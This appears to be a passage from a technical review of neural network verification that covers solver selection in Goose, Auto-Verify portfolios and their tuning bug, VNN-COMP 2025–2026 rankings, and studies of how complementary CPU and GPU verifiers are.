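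Kareem tested the selector by giving it the actual running times as features. It closed 99% of the gap to the virtual best solver, so the problem lay in the features. But even a perfect selector could have saved only 10%, and Kareem suggests that the configurations may have been too similar to tell apart.

The features were much better at predicting the answer. Among queries that the default solved, a simple classifier distinguished satisfiable from unsatisfiable ones with 98% accuracy. Always answering "unsatisfiable" would have been correct for about 89% of these queries. Features from a second extraction program reached only 92%. Adding timeouts as a third outcome lowered accuracy with the better features to 85%.

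A solver can use such a prediction to choose what to try first, but not as a substitute for a proof. A wrong guess slows the solver down without making the final answer wrong.

### Goose

Scott, Pan and colleagues (2022) combined selection with this kind of ordering in *Goose*. Their tool, also called Goose, does all its solving by calling 14 other procedures. Some are complete verifiers, such as Reluplex and nnenum, or general-purpose solvers, such as Gurobi. Others can only find counterexamples or can only prove some properties.

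Goose first rewrites the query as a list of alternatives. For example, to prove that a digit classifier always outputs "3" near some image, Goose has to rule out nine alternatives, one for each wrong digit.

A neural network then predicts how likely each alternative is to have a counterexample and how long each procedure would take on it. Scott and colleagues trained this network on 10,000 randomly generated queries, running every procedure on each for up to 30 seconds. Goose works through the alternatives from the most to the least likely to have a counterexample. On each, it runs the procedures one after another, starting with the one predicted to be fastest. If any alternatives remain unsolved at the end of a round, it starts another with a longer time limit.

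The expected running times also determine how long each procedure may run. Suppose a round allows 90 seconds for nine alternatives, or 10 seconds each, and the network predicts that three procedures will take 2, 10 and 100 seconds. If the network's outputs are natural logarithms of the running time, which is how the training data appear to record it, the formula divides the 10 seconds in inverse proportion to the predicted times. The procedures then get 8.2, 1.6 and 0.2 seconds. A procedure wrongly predicted to be slow gets little time at first, but its share grows with each round.

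Goose's approach is a compromise between selection and racing. A bad prediction delays the answer but does not use up the whole time limit, which can happen when the selector commits to one solver. After a timeout, Goose tries the same alternatives again, whereas Marabou's Split-and-Conquer splits the subproblem that timed out.

On more than 800 queries from the 2021 verification competition, Goose scored 42,917 seconds, against 81,456 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. The score is total wall-clock time, with each unsolved query counted as twice its time limit, so lower is better. Scott and colleagues report this as a 47.3% improvement, or a 1.9-fold speedup on this measure.

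They did not test selection, ordering and growing time limits separately, so the gain could come from any of them, or from having more procedures available. They report that the incomplete procedures were especially effective in the first round, and that projected gradient descent, which searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradients, was extremely effective on satisfiable queries. Much of the gain may therefore come from running fast methods briefly before slower ones. TACO similarly gained on satisfiable queries by trying many cubes briefly.

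Other researchers would have trouble checking this. A 2023 thesis on portfolios found no public implementation of Goose, and the project page still describes the tool as "upcoming". *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents ABONN, which uses a similar ordering idea within a single verifier. It gives priority to subproblems that look likely to contain a counterexample instead of searching the tree breadth-first.

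### Racing whole verifiers with Auto-Verify

The gains from tuning Gurobi may not carry over to verifiers that rely on bound propagation on GPUs, such as α,β-CROWN. Spek (2023) tested portfolios of newer verifiers in a thesis on Auto-Verify, an open-source package that installs four verifiers, tunes them, builds portfolios with Hydra and runs them in parallel. Three of the verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Oval-BaB and VeriNet, can use GPUs, while nnenum runs on CPUs.

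Every run, whether of one verifier or a portfolio, used the same machine, with 32 CPU cores and two GPUs. The members of a portfolio divided this hardware between them. Hydra had 24 hours to build each portfolio from verifiers with either default or tuned settings. The table gives the total wall-clock time and the number of unsolved queries. The time limit per query was five minutes for images and ten minutes for the lattice networks, whose structure makes them easier to verify.

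| Queries | α,β-CROWN alone | Portfolio, default settings | Portfolio, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (2,500) | 55,210 s, 99 unsolved | 36,929 s, 92 unsolved | 40,024 s, 104 unsolved |
| CIFAR-10 (3,300) | 168,240 s, 482 unsolved | 152,958 s, 430 unsolved | 265,894 s, 808 unsolved |
| Lattice networks (32) | 6,213 s, 10 unsolved | 6,188 s, 10 unsolved | 6,169 s, 10 unsolved |

α,β-CROWN was the best single verifier on all three sets. Racing it against others with default settings gave speedups of 1.5 on digits and 1.1 on CIFAR-10, and reduced the number of unsolved queries by factors of 1.08 and 1.12. On the lattice networks the speedup was only 1.004. Spek reports 1.007, but that figure belongs to the tuned portfolio.

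On digits, the portfolio saved time mostly on easy queries. nnenum was the fastest member on 90% of the solved queries. Its median time when it ran alone was 2.6 seconds, compared with 9.4 for α,β-CROWN and 2.5 for the portfolio. Saving about seven seconds on each of 2,500 queries would account for 17,000 of the 18,300 seconds saved. The portfolio solved only seven more queries than α,β-CROWN.

On CIFAR-10, a portfolio also protects against crashes. α,β-CROWN stopped with an error on about 9% of the queries and nnenum on 82%. Spek counts these queries as unsolved, so α,β-CROWN may have failed on some of the 52 additional queries that the portfolio solved because it crashed, rather than because the queries were hard.

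Tuning made the portfolios worse on both image sets. Spek blames long running times, very different queries and unreliable software. If every run reached the five-minute limit, only 288 runs would fit in 24 hours in sequence, too few to judge many configurations on thousands of queries. Randomly chosen settings also made α,β-CROWN fail on 30% of sampled digit queries.

### A bug in the tuned portfolios

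A simpler explanation may be a bug in Auto-Verify. Cotino (2025) reports in *Investigating the effectiveness of complementary NNENUM portfolios for neural network verification* that Auto-Verify ran every member of a portfolio with its default settings, even if Hydra had chosen others. If the bug was already there in 2023, Spek's tuned portfolios also ran with default settings.

The tuned CIFAR-10 portfolio fits this suspicion. Its two configurations of α,β-CROWN were fastest on 49% and 47% of the solved queries, about what two identical copies would produce. But the results on the lattice networks are evidence against it. The tuned and default portfolios contained the same three verifiers there, yet the tuned one produced errors on 28% of the queries and the default one on none.

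After the bug was fixed, Cotino built 17 portfolios with one to three configurations of nnenum for digit networks, using between 8 and 512 training queries. The default averaged 47 seconds of wall-clock time per query and timed out on 143 queries. The tuned portfolios averaged between 51 and 93 seconds and timed out on 161 to 433 queries. They did no better on their own training queries.

Splitting the 32 cores between configurations can't explain this, since single tuned configurations were also slower than the default. Cotino suspects a fault in the tuning procedure. Oddly, the published results also show exactly the same averages, timeouts and scores for portfolios with one and two configurations at 16, 32 and 64 training queries. Either the second configuration never made a difference or someone copied the numbers by mistake.

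The contrast with MIPVerify may also reflect differences in the verifiers and in tuning effort. König, Hoos and van Rijn tuned each portfolio for 192 hours, eight times as long as Cotino, and started from an optimiser whose defaults have to suit all kinds of problems. nnenum's defaults may leave less room for improvement. According to Spek, nnenum's team used the same settings for every set of competition queries, while the teams behind the other three verifiers in Auto-Verify used different settings for each set.

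## Comparisons between verifiers

All four verifiers in Spek's portfolios had competed in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has compared whole verifiers every year since 2020. Competing tools usually differ in their bounding methods, hardware and settings as well as in their parallelism, so the results are weaker evidence about parallel design than ablation experiments provide. But the competition covers many more kinds of network, and its results show which combinations work well in practice.

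### How the competition works

A VNN-COMP query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Researchers propose sets of related queries, called benchmarks, and choose the time limits. The rules cap the sum of a benchmark's limits at six hours, so large benchmarks have short limits per query. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, the 186 collision-avoidance queries had 116 seconds each and 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers had 20 seconds each.

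Each team chooses one of three cloud machines, which the organisers treat as equal in cost. One has 64 virtual CPUs and no GPU, another has 32 virtual CPUs and a GPU with 24 GB of memory, and the third has 8 virtual CPUs and an older 16 GB GPU. The organisers run all the tools themselves.

A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and an unsolved query earns nothing. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample to decide which is right. They then scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and add up the scores across benchmarks.

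Verifiers have earned no extra points for speed since 2025. On the first collision-avoidance query of 2026, nnenum took 0.99 seconds on a CPU machine, α,β-CROWN took 2.37 seconds on a GPU machine, and NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, took 98.3 seconds. All three earned 10 points. A speedup therefore affects the score only if it brings a query under its time limit.

### The 2025 and 2026 results

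α,β-CROWN won both years. In 2025 it scored 1,600 points on 16 benchmarks under one of the two scoring schemes that Kaulen and colleagues published, so no tool beat it on any benchmark. In 2026 it scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 in the main track, with full marks on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 2,278.6.

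The table lists the top eight verifiers of 2026, plus Marabou, by the kind of parallelism their developers describe.

| Verifier | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Score in 2026 | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 2,344.0 | GPU batches, with cutting planes shared between subproblems |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | 2,278.6 | Branch and bound on a GPU |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,813.6 | GPU batches (it ran on a CPU machine in 2025) |
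| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1,725.5 | GPU batches, with pooled learned clauses |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,149.5 | Several CPU cores, with a GPU for one probabilistic method |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 1,055.5 | GPU batches |
| Bright | – | 7 | 1,000.5 | GPU-accelerated bound propagation |
| n2v | – | 8 | 984.5 | Batches of linear programs |
| Marabou | – | – | – | CPU splitting (second in 2023) |

None of the leading teams describes running different solvers in parallel and taking the first answer. Marabou did this in 2021. Agate, which came last in 2026 with a score of zero, ran a search for counterexamples alongside a prover on the same GPU. A late bug made its counterexamples invalid, so the score isn't evidence against this design.

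### What the rankings reveal about parallel design

The rankings support the organisers' conclusion in both years that the strongest tools combine branch and bound with linear bound propagation on a GPU. It is harder to tell how much of their lead comes from the GPU, because the competition never runs the same bounding method on both CPU and GPU machines. Xu and colleagues found that a GPU verifier with loose bounds was slower than one with tight bounds on a single CPU core. PyRAT came third on a CPU machine in 2025 and third on a GPU machine in 2026, but its rivals, the benchmarks and PyRAT itself had all changed.

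Many queries need no search. The baseline tool SuperSimple follows the network's gradients to look for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation on the whole query without splitting it. Running on a CPU machine, it solved 1,551 of the 3,373 main-track queries, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but completed only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Parallel search therefore could not have made much difference on roughly half of the queries that α,β-CROWN solved, and the rest are mostly proofs.

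Some benchmarks test search better because their proposers removed the easy queries. For the CIFAR-100 networks, the proposers filtered out everything that plain bound propagation proves, and SuperSimple proved nothing. α,β-CROWN completed 127 proofs, Vibecheck 125, NeuralSAT 104 and PyRAT 88. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both bound subproblems in GPU batches and reuse what they learn from closed ones. The gap between them could come from cutting planes, branching rules or settings, and the competition results are not enough to separate the effects of these.

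Errors also affect the ranking. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 sentence-classifier queries, but the organisers rejected 86 of its answers, so its points total was negative and its score on that benchmark was zero. Eight more rejected answers also reduced its score to zero on a benchmark designed to catch unsound verifiers. If all 94 had counted as unsolved, NeuralSAT would have scored about 1,866 and overtaken PyRAT for third place.

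The organisers can't catch every error. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, proved all 200 queries about vision transformers, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. ACT's result may be correct, but the benchmark's proposers had removed queries with known counterexamples and warn that the benchmark may therefore miss unsound answers. Scores are scaled to the best tool's result, so ACT's result also lowered α,β-CROWN's score by 38.5 points.

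The tools also differ in how much their developers tune them. Teams choose their settings before the organisers release the final queries, but they already know the benchmarks. Many teams adjust their settings between benchmarks, while NeuralSAT's developers use the same settings throughout. α,β-CROWN's developers also proposed 7 of the 24 main-track benchmarks in 2026, so they knew those networks particularly well.

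One benchmark translates 100 random SAT formulas, each with at most 100 variables, into ReLU networks. Four tools solved all 100: α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright. Clause learning gave NeuralSAT no visible advantage, but an ordinary SAT solver would solve formulas this small almost instantly, and harder ones might reveal differences between the tools.

### An independent study of complementarity

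König, Annelot Bosman, Holger Hoos and Jan van Rijn compared verifiers using their default settings, as an outside user would. Their 2024 study, which König includes in the thesis, used 79 published image classifiers, 41 for digits and 38 for CIFAR-10. For each network, they checked whether small changes to each of 100 images could alter its classification.

Five verifiers ran on a single CPU core with 3 GB of memory: Marabou, Neurify, nnenum, VeriNet and BaBSB, an early branch-and-bound tool. Three ran on a GPU: α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and BaDNB, which belongs to the same framework as Oval-BaB. Every verifier had an hour per query. The CPU tools could not run in parallel on one core, so the study compares methods more than parallel designs.

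The researchers measured complementarity in two ways. A verifier's marginal contribution is the number of queries that only it solves. Its Shapley value is the average number of queries it adds when the verifiers join a portfolio one at a time, over every possible order. Suppose A and B solve the same 100 queries and C solves 10 others. A and B each have a marginal contribution of 0, although removing both would leave 100 more queries unsolved, and each has a Shapley value of 50. C scores 10 on both measures.

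The table compares the best single verifier with a virtual best solver on ReLU networks, with 2,500 queries in each row.

| Verifiers and queries | Best single verifier | Solved by it | Solved by at least one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five on CPU, digits | VeriNet | 1,799 | 1,913 | 6.3% |
| Five on CPU, CIFAR-10 | Neurify | 915 | 972 | 6.2% |
| Three on GPU, digits | α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 2,308 | 2.7% |
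| Three on GPU, CIFAR-10 | BaDNB | 2,332 | 2,364 | 1.4% |

König describes the verifiers as strongly complementary, and on individual queries they were. On the digit networks, each CPU verifier solved between 16 and 26 queries that none of the other four did. α,β-CROWN, the best GPU verifier on those networks, had a marginal contribution of zero because MN-BaB or BaDNB also solved every query it did. But a user who knew the best verifier for each dataset would have missed only 1% to 6% of the queries that the whole set could solve.

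Much of the complementarity came from differences in what the verifiers' software supports. Each CPU verifier failed on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 queries for reasons other than time or memory, mostly because it could not process the network. Neurify rejected many digit networks because of their input shape. BaDNB left 1,312 digit queries unsolved, largely for similar reasons, yet it was the best GPU verifier on CIFAR-10. A portfolio helps in such cases because it can fall back on another verifier, as it did with crashes in Spek's experiments.

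A comparison may also count a verifier's errors as strengths. Nobody knows the true answer to most of these queries, so a false proof that no other tool contradicts would look like a unique contribution.

### CPU and GPU verifiers at equal cost

An hour on a GPU costs more than an hour on a CPU core, so the researchers also compared the CPU and GPU verifiers at equal cost. They took Amazon's prices for roughly similar machines, $0.0464 an hour for a small CPU machine and $2.176 for a GPU machine, and divided the GPU verifiers' time by the price ratio of 46.9, which left about 77 seconds per query. König calls the comparison illustrative because it rests on many assumptions.

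The GPU verifiers still solved more queries. α,β-CROWN solved 2,245 digit queries and VeriNet solved 1,799, while BaDNB solved 2,217 CIFAR-10 queries and Neurify solved 915. α,β-CROWN solved only two fewer digit queries under the 77-second limit than under the longer one, so making it 47 times as fast would have added only two solved queries under the shorter limit. Counting solved queries, as VNN-COMP does, can therefore hide very large speedups.

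The CPU verifiers added little to the GPU ones at this perturbation size. On digits, Marabou, Neurify and VeriNet each accounted for 6% of the total marginal contribution, MN-BaB for 71% and BaDNB for 12%. König gives only the percentages, but they fit a total of 17 queries, with one from each CPU verifier. When the researchers pooled nine perturbation sizes, Marabou's share rose to 44%, the largest of any tool. Its contribution among the CPU verifiers had also grown steeply with perturbation size.

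König then applied the same measures to the 2022 competition, where developers had tuned their tools. Among the GPU verifiers, only α,β-CROWN had a positive marginal contribution in any category. When CPU verifiers were included, Marabou solved 36 queries on convolutional networks that no other tool solved, while α,β-CROWN solved 312 in total. König attributes the smaller complementarity among GPU tools mainly to the competition's narrower set of networks, 17 compared with 79.

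In a later study, verifiers tuned to the benchmarks had strengths too similar to make a portfolio worthwhile, and König suggests that the tuning may be why. Comparisons that use default settings may therefore overstate the benefit of combining well-tuned verifiers.

### Why a virtual best solver overstates the gain

A virtual best solver gives every member the full hardware but counts the resources used by only one of them. Five CPU verifiers together solved the 1,913 digit queries in the table, each with an hour on one core, so a query could use up to five core-hours. VeriNet alone solved 1,799, using at most one core-hour per query.

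The gain shrank when König divided a single hour of CPU time between two verifiers. With 1,800 seconds each, nnenum and VeriNet together solved 1,817 digit queries and kept only 18 of the 114 extra queries, partly because the other three verifiers were left out. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 queries and kept 48 of the 57 extra ones, probably because Neurify solved most of its queries quickly.

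If k verifiers race on one machine and each runs k times slower as a result, the race takes k times as long as the virtual best solver. It is then faster than the best single verifier only on queries where that verifier is more than k times slower than the fastest one in the race. Verifiers that share a GPU must also divide its memory, so they have to use smaller batches.

The loss is smaller when the members need different hardware. A GPU verifier may leave many of the 32 virtual CPUs on a competition machine idle, and a CPU verifier could use them without slowing it much. This may help explain why Spek's portfolio, which included the CPU verifier nnenum, did better on digits than α,β-CROWN alone.

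In Wu and colleagues' 2020 experiments with Marabou, adding Neurify to the Marabou configurations markedly improved the virtual-best curve. Neurify was about 37 times as fast as Marabou on the collision-avoidance proofs, but Marabou solved more of the digit queries.

Each tool had eight cores, so the combined curve represents at least sixteen. In this case, most of the gain would remain on eight cores, because Neurify would still be about 19 times as fast on those proofs even if halving its cores doubled its time. But a user could get most of this benefit without racing the tools, by sending queries with five inputs to Neurify and image queries to Marabou.
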